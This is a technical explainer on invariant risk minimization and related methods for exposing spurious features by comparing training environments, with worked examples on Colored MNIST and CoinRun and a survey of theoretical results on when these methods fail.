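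Having several shortcuts also makes it harder to tell whether a model relies on any one of them. One test is to change the suspected feature and see whether the prediction changes. When a network used eight redundant features, changing one rarely changed the prediction, because the other seven still supported it. In three of five training runs, this test detected none of the eight shortcuts. A more sensitive test, which measured how much each change shifted the network's confidence, detected all eight. An agent may therefore still rely on a suspected proxy even if its behaviour does not change when a developer moves that proxy.

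The linear account is probably incomplete. *MiMu* (2025) proposes a method for reducing several shortcuts at once in transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. It describes the interaction between shortcuts as still unknown. In some of its experiments, the model seemed to rely less on a strong shortcut when it was combined with a weak one, which we would not expect if their effects simply added up.

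The usual tests of a repaired model miss the same spurious features as the repair. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, points out that these tests confirm only that a model avoids specific known shortcuts, not that it now relies on features relevant to the task. Worst-group accuracy has this limitation because the developer defines its groups using the same list of features as the repair. An agent trained with randomly placed coins could pass every test of coin position and still be pursuing yellow objects rather than coins.

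Alavi also derives a statistical guarantee for the error rate of a repaired model, but it covers only the kinds of edit that the developer has tried. No method that only observes the training data could guarantee more, because two different causal explanations can produce exactly the same data but imply that different features will remain reliable. Choosing between them requires further information, such as a record of where each example came from.

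## How can comparing environments expose a feature that nobody named?

Before training a model, practitioners usually shuffle their data so that the training and test sets look alike, which often discards an existing record of where each example came from. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) argue in *Invariant Risk Minimization* that shuffling destroys the information that separates a lasting correlation from an accidental one. Their example is MNIST, a standard set of images of handwritten digits. The original digits came from different writers under different conditions, but the makers of MNIST mixed them so that the training and test sets would contain similar writers. As a result, the data no longer showed which patterns held for every writer.

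Suppose 80% of the cow photographs from one country show green pasture, compared with 90% from another. In the pooled photographs, cows and grass are correlated. Comparing the two countries reveals that the strength of this correlation varies, while a cow's shape identifies it equally well in both. An algorithm can detect this difference even if nobody has suggested that grass might be a problem.

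Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, give a numerical case in which pooling hides the answer completely. Each image has a shape and a colour, and either one can agree or disagree with the label. The pooled data look like this:

| | Colour agrees | Colour disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| Shape agrees | 63.75% | 11.25% |
| Shape disagrees | 21.25% | 3.75% |

Shape therefore agrees with the label 75% of the time and colour 85% of the time. But two quite different pairs of environments, mixed in equal parts, produce exactly this table:

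| | Environment 1 | Environment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Case A: shape agrees | 75% | 75% |
| Case A: colour agrees | 80% | 90% |
| Case B: shape agrees | 80% | 70% |
| Case B: colour agrees | 85% | 85% |

Shape is the stable feature in case A and colour in case B. An algorithm that receives only the pooled data must give the same answer in both cases, so it will be wrong in one of them. The environment labels are enough to tell the cases apart.

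### Testing sets of variables

*Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015) presented an earlier statistical method based on this idea. The relation between a target variable and all its direct causes stays the same when something interferes with the other variables, provided that nothing interferes with the target itself. The method, invariant causal prediction, tests whether each subset of the measured variables predicts the target in the same way in every environment. It keeps only the variables that appear in all the subsets that pass. The researcher does not need to know what differed between the environments.

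One of their examples comes from gene-knockout experiments. The activity of one gene varied much more in the knockout data than in ordinary data, so a model with no predictors failed the test. Once they accounted for the activity of a second gene, the difference was no longer significant.

This approach is hard to apply to images. The number of subsets doubles with every added variable, so 20 variables give over a million. The variables in a photograph are also pixels, and no single pixel causes anyone to call the picture a cow. Arjovsky and colleagues wanted a method that would compute suitable features from the pixels and test those features for stability.

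### One coefficient that stays put

They introduce their method with an example that has one cause and one effect of the quantity to be predicted:

$$X_1 \leftarrow N(0,\sigma^2), \qquad Y \leftarrow X_1 + N(0,\sigma^2), \qquad X_2 \leftarrow Y + N(0,1)$$

Here $N(0,\sigma^2)$ is random noise with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$. The task is to predict $Y$ from $X_1$, which causes it, and $X_2$, which it causes. There are two training environments, with $\sigma^2 = 10$ in the first and $\sigma^2 = 20$ in the second. A linear regression in each environment gives these coefficients:

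| Variables used | Environment 1 | Environment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| $X_1$ only | 1 | 1 |
| $X_2$ only | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| $X_1$ and $X_2$ | 0.09 and 0.91 | 0.05 and 0.95 |

Only the regression on $X_1$ keeps the same coefficient across environments. $Y$ is $X_1$ plus noise, so the best coefficient is 1 however strong the noise is. $X_2$ is $Y$ plus a fixed amount of noise. When $Y$ varies more, that noise matters less, and the best coefficient for $X_2$ rises.

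The other coefficients change only slightly. Dropping $X_2$ and using $X_1$ alone raises the mean squared error from 0.91 to 10 in the first environment and from 0.95 to 20 in the second. Dropping $X_2$ helps only when the conditions change. If someone sets $X_2$ to one million, a rule that gives it a weight of 0.91 will predict about 910,000, while the rule based on $X_1$ works as well as before.

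A rule that always predicts zero also stays the same in every environment, so stability alone is not enough. The aim is to find the most accurate stable rule.

Several established methods fail to find the correct rule here. Ordinary training (ERM) gives $X_2$ a large weight because that lowers the average error. Another option is to minimize the error in the worst environment, which amounts to group DRO with environments as the groups. Arjovsky and colleagues show that this is equivalent to minimizing some weighted average of the environments' errors, and minimizing any such average still produces a rule that relies on $X_2$. That rule works well for noise levels between those of the two training environments, but not far outside that range. Invariant causal prediction also fails, because it requires the prediction errors to have the same distribution in every environment. The correct rule's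 errors have a variance of 10 in one environment and 20 in the other, so the method would reject it.

### The IRM objective

Invariant risk minimization (IRM) turns the search for a stable and accurate rule into an optimization problem:

$$\min_{\Phi,\,w} \; \sum_{e} R^e(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar w} R^e(\bar w \circ \Phi) \;\text{ for every } e$$

The function $\Phi$ turns an input into features, and the classifier $w$ turns those features into a prediction, so $w \circ \Phi$ applies $\Phi$ first and then $w$. As before, $R^e$ is the expected error in environment $e$, and $e$ runs over the training environments. Without the condition on the right, this would be ordinary training. The condition requires $w$ to be the best classifier for these features in each environment separately. In the example above, $w = 1$ meets this condition if $\Phi$ keeps only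 $X_1$, but no $w$ meets it if $\Phi$ keeps only $X_2$, because the best coefficient is 0.95 in one environment and 0.98 in the other.

This problem is very hard to solve for a neural network, because checking the condition for a single candidate $\Phi$ means training a new classifier in every environment. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore propose an approximation called IRMv1:

$$\min_{\Phi} \; \sum_{e} \Big[ R^e(\Phi) + \lambda \, \big\| \nabla_{w\,|\,w=1.0}\, R^e(w \cdot \Phi) \big\|^2 \Big]$$

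Now $\Phi$ makes the whole prediction, and $w$ is a number, fixed at 1, that multiplies the output. $\nabla$ is the slope of the error as $w$ moves away from 1. If the slope is zero in some environment, making all predictions slightly bolder or slightly more cautious would not reduce the error there. If it is not zero, a different classifier would do better in that environment, and the squared slope is added as a penalty. $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty relative to the error, and $\lambda = 0$ gives ordinary training.

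In *Invariant Risk Minimization Games*, Ahuja, Shanmugam and colleagues (2020) look for the same predictors without fixing $w$. They train one classifier per environment, average the classifiers' outputs, and stop when changing any one classifier alone can't lower the error in its environment.

### Colored MNIST

Arjovsky and colleagues tested IRMv1 on Colored MNIST, a set of digit images with an artificial spurious feature. They made it in three steps:

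1. Give the digits 0 to 4 the label 0 and the digits 5 to 9 the label 1.
2. Flip the label of a random 25% of the images.
3. Colour each image red or green according to its label, but use the wrong colour for 20% of the images in the first training environment, 10% in the second and 90% in the test environment.

Because of the flipped labels, no rule based on shape can be right more than 75% of the time. A rule based on colour is right 80% of the time in one training environment and 90% in the other, so ordinary training favours that rule. In the test environment, it is right only 10% of the time.

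A classifier that uses only colour is right 85% of the time across the pooled training data, so its best output is the matching log-odds, $\log(0.85/0.15) = 1.73$. That output is slightly overconfident in the first environment and slightly underconfident in the second. With the usual error measure for classifiers (cross-entropy), the slopes are 1.73 × 0.05 = 0.087 and −0.087, and their squares add up to a penalty of 0.015. A classifier that uses only shape is right 75% of the time in both environments, so its slopes are zero and it has no penalty. Its total error is higher, at 1.12 compared with 0.85 for colour. The shape classifier therefore scores better than this colour classifier once the penalty weight $\lambda$ exceeds about 19.

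The table gives accuracy in percent for the trained networks:

| Method | Training environments | Test environment |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.4 | 17.1 |
| IRMv1 | 70.8 | 66.9 |
| Ordinary training on greyscale images | 73.5 | 73.0 |
| Best possible rule based on shape | 75 | 75 |

IRMv1 lost 17 points in training and gained 50 in the test. It did somewhat worse than a network that was never given the colours, so it probably still used them to some extent.

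The comparison was not quite fair, however. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) reports that the original researchers chose the settings for IRMv1 partly by its accuracy in the test environment, which is oracle selection. Kamath and colleagues repeated the experiment with many random settings and looked at the whole range of results. In the test environment, IRMv1 still did much better than ordinary training. But if they had chosen a network using only the training environments, it would have done worse in the test environment than always predicting zero. The method can work on this problem, but it is difficult to tell from the training data which run has worked.

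Lin and colleagues also built case B from their example, where colour is stable and shape is spurious, to check whether IRMv1 was simply better suited to shape than to colour. IRMv1 reached 66.4% test accuracy on the original version and 84.7% on the reversed one, while ordinary training reached 14.5% and 80.1%. The pooled frequencies were the same in both versions, so IRMv1 must have used the environment labels to find the right feature each time.

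The method also worked in a simple experiment on text. Choe, Ham and Park (2020), in *An Empirical Study of Invariant Risk Minimization*, took sentences labelled as positive or negative and flipped 25% of the labels. They then ended most of the positive ones with a full stop and most of the negative ones with an exclamation mark, and reversed this pattern in the test data. Ordinary training reached 30.4% accuracy on the test data and IRMv1 reached 61.4%, almost the same as a model trained without the added punctuation (61.5%).

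### The same problem with two bits

Kamath and colleagues also reduce Colored MNIST to a version small enough to check by hand. The label $Y$, the digit's shape $X_1$ and its colour $X_2$ are each +1 or −1. Each environment is described by two numbers, which give how often shape and colour, in that order, disagree with the label. The training environments are (0.25, 0.1) and (0.25, 0.2), and the test environment is (0.25, 0.9). The error is half the squared difference between prediction and label.

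Ordinary training predicts the average label for each combination of shape and colour in the pooled data:

| | $X_2 = 1$ | $X_2 = -1$ |
|---|---|---|
| $X_1 = 1$ | 0.89 | −0.31 |
| $X_1 = -1$ | 0.31 | −0.89 |

The sign of the prediction always follows colour, and shape affects only its size.

IRM allows fewer predictors. When $X_1 = 1$, the label is +1 in 75% of cases and −1 in the rest, so its average is 0.5 in both environments. When $X_2 = 1$, the average label is 0.8 in the first environment and 0.6 in the second, so no single classifier based on colour is optimal in both. A classifier that uses both shape and colour fails for the same reason. Apart from always predicting zero, the only predictor that meets IRM's condition outputs 0.5 when $X_1 = 1$ and −0.5 when $X_1 = -1$.

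That predictor has an error of 0.375 in every environment, including the test. Ordinary training produces a predictor with an average error of 0.218 in the training environments but 0.985 in the test, which is worse than the 0.5 from always predicting zero. IRMv1's penalty leads to the same predictor as the full IRM problem here, but it can select a worse one when the labels contain less noise.

### Equal errors instead of equal classifiers

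The main variant of IRM compares the errors themselves. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (2020) proposes V-REx, which adds the variance of the errors to the usual objective:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \sum_{e=1}^{m} R^e(\theta) + \beta \, \mathrm{Var}\big(R^1(\theta), \dots, R^m(\theta)\big)$$

Here $\theta$ is the network's weights, $m$ is the number of training environments, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty, as $\lambda$ does in IRMv1. A classifier that uses colour is wrong for 20% of the images in one environment and 10% in the other, so it incurs a penalty. One that uses shape is wrong for 25% in both, so it incurs none. V-REx may therefore make a model worse in its best environment to even out the errors.

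Risk extrapolation is named for its assumption that later environments will differ in the same way as the training environments do, but perhaps by much more. In Colored MNIST, colour predicts the label correctly 80% of the time in one training environment and 90% in the other. The test environment, at 10%, lies on the same line but far outside that interval. Its probabilities equal eight times those of the first training environment minus seven times those of the second. The error of a classifier that uses colour keeps rising along this line towards the test environment, so only a classifier with equal errors in both training environments avoids the increase.

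Minimizing the error in the worst training environment protects only against mixtures of the two training environments, and that method reached 22.3% accuracy in the test environment. V-REx reached 68.7%, slightly above IRMv1's 66.9%, again with settings tuned on the test environment.

Equal errors are the wrong target when one environment is noisier than another. In the example with $X_1$ and $X_2$, the correct rule has errors of 10 and 20, and the rule that also uses $X_2$ has errors of 0.91 and 0.95. V-REx would favour the second rule because its training errors are lower and closer together. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* reports that V-REx performs poorly when label noise differs between environments, while IRM succeeds. V-REx does better than IRM when the mix of inputs also changes, for instance when some digits are more common in one environment than the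 other.

### What has to vary

All these methods depend on the spurious correlation changing from one training environment to another. If both of the two-bit training environments have the same colour error rate, 0.15, the average label for each combination of shape and colour is identical in both. The predictor from ordinary training is then optimal in each environment, so it meets IRM's condition. It also has the lowest training error of any predictor, so IRM selects it. Its error is 0.218 in training and 0.985 in the test, the same as without environment labels. V-REx selects the same predictor because its errors are equal in the two environments.

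Choe and colleagues tested this on Colored MNIST by varying the gap between the two colour error rates while keeping their average at 20%. They note that with no gap, no algorithm could tell the spurious correlation from the stable one. IRMv1 did better than ordinary training at any gap above zero, and better than chance once the gap reached 5 percentage points. With larger gaps, its accuracy came close to the 70.6% achieved by a model trained on greyscale images.

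A small gap is hard to exploit because the penalty shrinks with the square of the gap. In the calculation above, a gap of 10 points gave the colour classifier a penalty of 0.015. A gap of one point would give 0.00015, and $\lambda$ would have to be about 1,900 instead of 19 to make shape the better choice. With limited data, a gap that small may also be indistinguishable from chance.

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, derive a similar relation for a linear model. They measure the environments' diversity by $\gamma$, which in the simplest case is the largest difference between any two environments in the average value of a spurious feature. When $\gamma$ is zero, it can be impossible to identify the stable features even with unlimited data. When $\gamma$ is above zero, the amount of data needed is proportional to $1/\gamma^2$ for one type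 of shift they analyse, so halving $\gamma$ quadruples it. A few very different environments can therefore be more useful than many similar ones.

A large $\gamma$ also doesn't guarantee that a comparison will expose every spurious feature, because it may come from one feature while others hardly vary. For example, two sets of photographs from different countries could have very different backgrounds but the same watermark on the same kinds of picture. Comparing them would expose the background but not the watermark.

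The intended feature also has to be more stable than the spurious one. Choe and colleagues kept the colour error rates at 20% and 10% and also varied the label noise between environments. When the label noise differed by 5 points, IRMv1 still reached 70.4% test accuracy. When it differed by 10 points, as the colour error rate did, accuracy fell to about 50%. At larger differences, IRMv1 relied increasingly on colour and eventually did as badly as ordinary training. So the method favours whichever useful feature varies least between environments, and in real data that could be the wrong one.

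When the environments are identical, invariant causal prediction does not identify any variables as causal, because even the empty set of variables passes its test. IRM instead returns the ordinary predictor, and nothing in its training results shows that the comparison was uninformative. For someone worried about an unknown proxy goal, the result from invariant causal prediction is much more useful, even though it provides no working model.

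### The coin was always on the right

Comparing environments could not have exposed the coin's position in the original CoinRun training, because the coin was at the right end of every level. No matter how a developer divided the levels, an agent that goes right and an agent that goes to the coin would earn the same reward in each environment, so IRMv1 and V-REx would penalize neither. A comparison could only have stopped the agent from relying on something that varied between environments, such as a background that appeared with easy levels in one environment and hard levels in another.

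Suppose that a second designer had placed 2% of the coins at random. The environments would differ in the way IRM needs, but in tests by Langosco and colleagues, moving that many coins already made a large difference to ordinary training. Shah and colleagues report a similar result from their own version of CoinRun, where spreading the coins evenly over the rightmost 20% of each training level taught the agent to collect coins anywhere, without comparing environments. In CoinRun, the variation that IRM needs may therefore be enough to solve the problem without IRM.

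Colored MNIST differs from CoinRun because a quarter of its labels are wrong. Colour predicts the labels better than shape does, so ordinary training favours colour however many exceptions it sees. In CoinRun, the coin predicts the reward perfectly, and every moved coin counts against going right. In the imaginary conversation that closes their paper, Arjovsky and colleagues have a student argue that when some predictor can reach zero error, ordinary training can in principle find the stable predictor too, although it would need data from many environments.

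These methods are therefore most promising for tasks in which the proxy predicts the reward better than the intended feature does, or in which an agent keeps following a proxy despite many exceptions. The agents in Maze I, for example, kept relying on location even when the cheese was no longer always in the same square. But a comparison would still require batches of mazes in which the cheese's usual location differed.

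### Choosing the environments

Comparing environments requires data collected under conditions that make the unknown feature vary, but collecting it doesn't require naming the feature. A developer can gather photographs from several countries, cameras and years without suspecting that grass matters, and grass may happen to vary among them. But a developer who doesn't know that grass is the spurious feature cannot check whether it varied.

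Zhou and colleagues suggest a rough check of the data's diversity. For each feature, they calculate its correlation with the label in every environment and subtract the lowest value from the highest. They then take the median of these differences over all features. If the median is near zero, comparing the environments will probably achieve little. A high median is less informative, since it can occur even when the correlation between the label and the one feature that matters does not vary.

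Environments made by splitting an existing data set must also meet this requirement. Random halves follow the same distribution, so comparing them reveals nothing. Arjovsky and colleagues warn that splitting by an arbitrary variable can create differences but may also destroy the stable relation. In the extreme case, splitting the images by label would leave only one label in each environment, so shape would no longer predict anything within it. Peters and colleagues' safer rule is to split by a variable that the label cannot influence, such as one that was settled before the label was.

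The two students in the paper by Arjovsky and colleagues also distinguish "unknown" invariances, which IRM is meant to discover, from "known" ones, which a designer builds in through the network's structure or by altering the training data. Pasting birds onto new backgrounds enforces a known invariance. One student then suggests treating reinforcement learning episodes as environments, to learn which parts of an agent's behaviour reliably lead to reward. In CoinRun, where each episode takes place in one level, this could help only if some episodes came from a version of the game that placed coins differently.

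## When does invariant risk minimization fail?

Colored MNIST has one spurious feature, colour, and two training environments are enough to expose it. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) shows how many environments IRM needs when there are many such features.

### More environments than spurious features

Their model first draws a label $y$, which is +1 or −1, and then two sets of features:

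$$z_c \sim N(y\,\mu_c,\ \sigma_c^2 I), \qquad z_e \sim N(y\,\mu_e,\ \sigma_e^2 I)$$

The invariant features $z_c$ relate to the label in the same way in every environment. The environmental (spurious) features $z_e$ have averages $\mu_e$ and a variance $\sigma_e^2$ that change between environments. The learner receives only a mixture of the two, from which it could in principle recover both. It also has unlimited data from each environment, so any failure must come from the objective, not from too little data.

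The first theorem assumes that the mixture and the learned features are linear. If there are more training environments than environmental features, IRM finds the predictor that uses only the invariant features, barring unlucky coincidences. If there are equally many or fewer, the best solution to the IRM problem relies on environmental features.

This happens because features that vary individually can add up to something that does not vary. Take two environmental features, A and B, with these averages when the label is +1 (the signs flip when it is −1):

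| | A | B | A + B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training environment 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Training environment 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Test environment | −1 | −2 | −3 |

Suppose there is also one invariant feature with an average of 1, and every feature has a variance of 1. The best classifier based on A alone differs between the two training environments, as does the best one based on B alone, so IRM rejects both. But the sum of A and B predicts the label equally well in both environments, so it meets IRM's condition. A classifier that uses this sum and the invariant feature together is right 99% of the time in training, compared with 84% for the invariant feature alone. IRM therefore selects the combination, which is right only about 7% of the time in the test environment. A third training environment where A and B both average 1 would prevent this, because no weighted sum of A and B has the same non-zero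 average in all three.

Rosenfeld and colleagues also prove that a predictor can meet the condition without using the invariant features and still do better in training than one that relies on them. In the example, A + B alone is right 98% of the time. In their small calculations, such predictors kept their advantage until the number of environments roughly equaled the number of environmental features minus the number of invariant features.

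A photograph or a game level could have hundreds of spurious features. With 500 of them, a developer would need 501 environments, so photographs from ten countries would be far too few. The original guarantee by Arjovsky and colleagues required $d - r + d/r$ environments for an input of $d$ numbers and a learned representation of rank $r$, which could be even more. The reduced Colored MNIST images contain 392 numbers each, so with a single learned feature ($r = 1$) the formula gives 783 environments.

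These figures assume that the spurious features vary independently. If hundreds of them always grow stronger and weaker together, far fewer environments could be enough, but a developer who has not identified the features cannot check whether they do. Even a large number of environments may not be enough if the spurious feature never varies between them, as in CoinRun.

### Invariant near the training data, ordinary elsewhere

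When the mixture is not linear, as with images, counting environments stops helping. Rosenfeld and colleagues show this by constructing a predictor that looks invariant in training and is not:

1. Draw balls around the averages of each training environment's spurious features, large enough to contain nearly all of its examples.
2. Inside the balls, predict from the invariant features only.
3. Outside them, predict from all the features, as ordinary training (ERM) would.

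A network of this kind could ignore grass in photographs that resemble its training set and rely on it in all others.

The share of training examples outside the balls is at most

$$p_\epsilon = \exp\!\big(-d_e \min(\epsilon - 1,\ (\epsilon-1)^2)/8\big)$$

where $d_e$ is the number of environmental features and $\epsilon > 1$ sets the size of the balls. With 100 features and $\epsilon = 2$, that is about four examples in a million. IRM's penalty shrinks with the square of this share, so it is negligible. On those few examples the predictor also has more information than the invariant one, which tends to lower its training error, so it can end up with the better overall score.

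If a new environment is far enough from all the training environments, nearly every example in it falls outside the balls, and the predictor behaves like one from ordinary training. If the spurious correlations also reverse strongly enough, the predictor gets about 97% of the examples wrong. Rosenfeld and colleagues derive similar results for other methods, including V-REx.

The theorem proves that such a predictor exists and scores well, but not that training a network would produce it. The result also depends on training environments that leave most of the feature space empty. Kamath and colleagues point out that these environments barely overlap, which is why a representation can memorize them. Rosenfeld and colleagues accept that IRM would generalize if the training environments covered the whole space, but they expect ordinary training to do just as well then. Ordinary training did do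 well in CoinRun once the coin's position varied.

### A penalty that lets colour through

Kamath and colleagues found a fault in the step from IRM to its practical approximation, IRMv1. IRM compares its classifier with every other classifier on the same features, whereas IRMv1 only considers multiplying the classifier's output by a number. As the penalty weight $\lambda$ grows, IRMv1 approaches what can be called linear IRM, which requires the slope of the error with respect to that number to be exactly zero in every environment.

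In the two-bit version of Colored MNIST, full and linear IRM agree when shape disagrees with the label 25% of the time. Kamath and colleagues lowered that figure to 10%. Colour disagrees with the label 20% of the time in one training environment, 25% in the other and 90% in the test. Shape is now the better predictor even in training, which ought to make the problem easier. The table gives each method's output when the shape is +1, and its squared error (halved, as before):

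| | Output, colour +1 | Output, colour −1 | Training errors | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.15 and 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Full IRM | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.18 and 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Linear IRM | 0.96 | 0.29 | 0.15 and 0.17 | 0.38 |

Linear IRM relies on colour more than ordinary training does, and its test error is more than twice that of full IRM.

Léon Bottou, one of the inventors of IRM, supplied a short explanation. Write the predictor as $w_1X_1 + w_2X_2$, where $X_1$ is shape and $X_2$ is colour. Let $a$ be the average product of shape and label, which is 0.8 here, and $b$ the average product of colour and label, which is 0.6 and 0.5 in the two environments. The slope is zero when

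$$w_1^2 + w_2^2 + 2w_1w_2\,ab = w_1a + w_2b$$

Full IRM finds the solution $w_1 = a$ and $w_2 = 0$. But if $w_1 = 1/(2a)$, the two terms containing $b$ cancel, leaving $w_1^2 + w_2^2 = 1/2$. With $a = 0.8$, this gives $w_1 = 0.625$ and $w_2 = 0.33$, the linear IRM predictor in the table. Without $b$, the slope is zero at every colour error rate, so adding environments cannot exclude this predictor. Linear IRM will keep selecting it as long as colour is wrong less than 28% of the time in every environment.

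The slope is zero because this predictor is overconfident when shape and colour agree and underconfident when they disagree, and the two errors cancel exactly. Full IRM would exclude it because a more flexible classifier could correct each error separately.

All three predictors in the table follow the sign of the shape, so they all give the right yes-or-no answer in 90% of test cases and differ only in confidence. The extra solution exists only when the intended feature's error rate is below about 14.6% for squared-error loss or 7.7% for cross-entropy loss. In the original Colored MNIST, that error rate is 25%, which is above both thresholds.

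Kamath and colleagues then trained real networks on a matching version of Colored MNIST. IRMv1 lost its advantage and had about the same test error as ordinary training, though the theory predicted it would do worse. The failure was clearer in a network that processed the digit and the colour separately before combining them.

### Choosing between stable features

Full IRM can also select the wrong predictor, even when its training environments reveal every stable relation. Kamath and colleagues construct a case with two features that each take the values −1, 0 and 1. In every environment, the average label given either feature alone is 0.3 times that feature. The relation between the label and both features together changes across environments, so a predictor that meets IRM's condition can use either feature but not both.

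The environments also differ in how often the second feature is zero, and so uninformative. The predictor based on the first feature has an error of 0.47 in every environment. The predictor based on the second has an error of $0.47 + 0.09\,\theta$, where $\theta$ ranges from −1/6 to 1/3 and rises as zeros become more common. If $\theta$ is negative in all the training environments, IRM picks the second feature. In an environment where that feature is almost always zero, the error approaches 0.5, no better than always predicting zero. IRM's condition concerns what a feature implies about the label, which can stay the same even when the feature is nonzero too rarely to be useful.

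Kamath and colleagues also study when a few environments are enough. In the two-bit problem, any two environments with different colour error rates are enough to identify all the predictors that are stable at every other rate. More generally, almost any two environments are enough for full IRM if there are finitely many possible inputs and their probabilities follow an analytic function, a very smooth kind whose behaviour in one region determines it everywhere.

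This is much more optimistic than the theorem of Rosenfeld and colleagues because finitely many inputs can be grouped in only finitely many ways, so an accidental balance like that of A and B is unlikely. With continuous features, an algorithm can adjust the weights until the balance is exact.

Smoothness is also a strong assumption about the world. Suppose shape's error rate stays at 10% while colour's rises to 30%, after which colour's stays fixed and shape's starts to rise. The probabilities change continuously, but even infinitely many environments from the first stage would not show that shape later becomes less reliable.

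Sampling noise in finite data can also make IRM fail. Kamath and colleagues took three environments in which shape is wrong 25% of the time and shifted the error rates slightly, as random sampling would. In the first environment, the error rate for shape went from 25% to 24.5% and the rate for colour from 10% to 10.5%. No useful predictor was then exactly stable across the environments, and linear IRM returned the predictor that always outputs zero. IRMv1 tolerates small discrepancies because it penalizes them instead of forbidding them, but it also collapsed to zero once $\lambda$ was large enough. So $\lambda$ has to be large enough to discourage the use of colour but small enough that sampling noise doesn't push the predictor to zero, and the researchers knew of no principled way to choose it.

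### Networks that fit every training example

Modern networks are often large enough to fit their training data perfectly, and the penalty in IRMv1 then almost vanishes. Suppose a network gives every training example log-odds of 10 in favour of its correct label. With cross-entropy, the slope in each environment is $-10/(1+e^{10})$, or about −0.00045, and the penalty is the square of that, about 0.0000002. The penalty is the same whether the network recognized the digit, used the colour or memorized each image.

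Wald, Yona and colleagues (2022), in *Malign Overfitting*, proved that the problem goes beyond this particular penalty. They consider linear classifiers with many more dimensions than training examples and two training environments. Each example is the sum of a core signal, a spurious signal whose strength depends on the environment, and noise. The measure of success is the robust error, which is the error at the worst possible strength of the spurious signal. For suitable signal strengths, three statements each hold with a probability of at least 99%:

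- A particular two-stage algorithm finds a classifier with a robust error as low as one likes.
- A simple averaging rule separates all the training examples by a margin.
- Any classifier that a learning rule produces from the data, if it separates them by a margin, has a robust error of at least 50%.

Some classifiers in this setting fit all the examples and ignore the spurious signal, but no algorithm can reliably find them. With so many dimensions, a classifier can usefully learn only from the directions of its training examples, so it is in effect a weighted sum of those examples. To fit the first environment's examples by a margin, the sum must give them substantial weight, and each of them carries the spurious signal. If that signal is strong enough relative to the core signal, it dominates the resulting classifier.

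The theorem shows only that this happens for some parameters. It is strongest when one environment has far fewer examples than the other. In simulations with 800 examples from one environment and 100 from the other, Wald and colleagues compared ordinary training with five other methods, including IRMv1, V-REx and group DRO. With few dimensions, the five methods clearly improved robust accuracy. As the number of dimensions grew, they all reached perfect training accuracy and lost their advantage, and IRMv1 became practically identical to ordinary training.

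The two-stage algorithm avoids this by enforcing invariance only after most of the learning is done. It trains a separate classifier in each environment on half of the data, then uses the other half to choose only the two weights for combining the classifiers. Ignoring noise, suppose the first classifier has learned the core signal plus the full spurious signal, and the second has learned the core signal plus half of the spurious signal. Subtracting half of the first from the second leaves only core signal. Two weights are too few to memorize a data set, so the invariance condition still constrains them. Last-layer retraining, which Wald and colleagues list among similar methods, also makes its correction in a second step.

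They also tested a version of their algorithm on Waterbirds, with a penalty meant to equalize the false negative rate (the share of positive examples a classifier misses) across the two backgrounds. In a single-stage classifier, the penalty stopped working at about 1,000 dimensions, where the classifier began to fit all its training data. In the two-stage version, it reduced the gap between backgrounds by 20% on average at every size. Because the environments were the backgrounds, this result supports the overfitting explanation but does not show that the method can find an unnamed feature.

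### Replies and repairs

One defense of IRM is that it helps only under particular kinds of distribution shift. *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (Ahuja, Wang and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes two kinds. In a covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes but the relation between the whole input and the label stays the same. IRM and ordinary training then converge on the same predictor and need similar amounts of data. In the second kind, a spurious feature is an effect of the label or shares a hidden cause with it. Ordinary training then stays biased even with unlimited data, while IRM comes close to the right predictor with a finite amount.

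They made three new versions of Colored MNIST for different kinds of shift. IRM did much better on the original and two of the new versions, but there was no clear winner under covariate shift. They also suggest that many human-labeled data sets contain no features caused by the label, because people label what they see in the picture. If so, IRM has less to offer on those data sets. Their guarantee for the favourable case requires on the order of $n^p$ environments, where $n$ is the dimension of the data and $p$ is the degree of the polynomial that relates the variables. With 100 dimensions and a quadratic relation, that is on the order of 10,000 environments. The reply therefore addresses the complaint that IRM lacks guarantees with finite data, but the guarantee still requires many environments.

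*Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues, 2021) proposes a second repair, which adds an information bottleneck to the objective to limit how much the learned features may retain about the input. The paper studies classification tasks in which the invariant features contain all the information about the label, and proves that invariance alone is not enough in such tasks, even with restrictions on how the data may shift. A classifier that gets every example right from the shape can also use colour a little without making any training errors, so the invariance objective does not force it to ignore colour. The bottleneck pushes the classifier to discard information it does not need.

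CoinRun is a task of this type, since touching the coin completely determines the reward. But in the original levels, reaching the right-hand end predicted the reward just as well. A bottleneck favours features that take little information to represent, and Langosco and colleagues expect "right" to be simpler than a coin. So a bottleneck that removes a redundant colour could also remove the coin and keep "right" as a proxy.

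*Unsupervised Representation Learning an Invariant Risk Minimization Perspective* (Norman and Meir, 2025) extends invariant risk minimization to unlabeled data by looking for features whose distribution is the same in every environment. One of its two methods finds these features with linear projections. The other trains a network to split its representation of each image into a part shared by all environments and a part specific to one. On images of digits with a white square in a different corner in each environment, the second method kept the digit and treated the square as specific to the environment.

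Without labels, different features count as stable. In the two-bit problem, half of the images are red in every environment and only the connection between colour and label varies, so colour by itself would pass Norman and Meir's test. Their methods can remove a feature that becomes more or less common, but a proxy goal usually depends on a feature whose connection with reward changes.

Norman and Meir also cite other work on the original problem. They credit two 2022 methods not described earlier, one by Zhou and colleagues and one by Lin and colleagues, with better results in very large networks. Lin and colleagues' method uses stochastic networks, which include random draws in their calculations. Norman and Meir also cite a 2023 proof by Toyota and Fukumizu that the IRM objective does lead to robust predictors under suitable assumptions.

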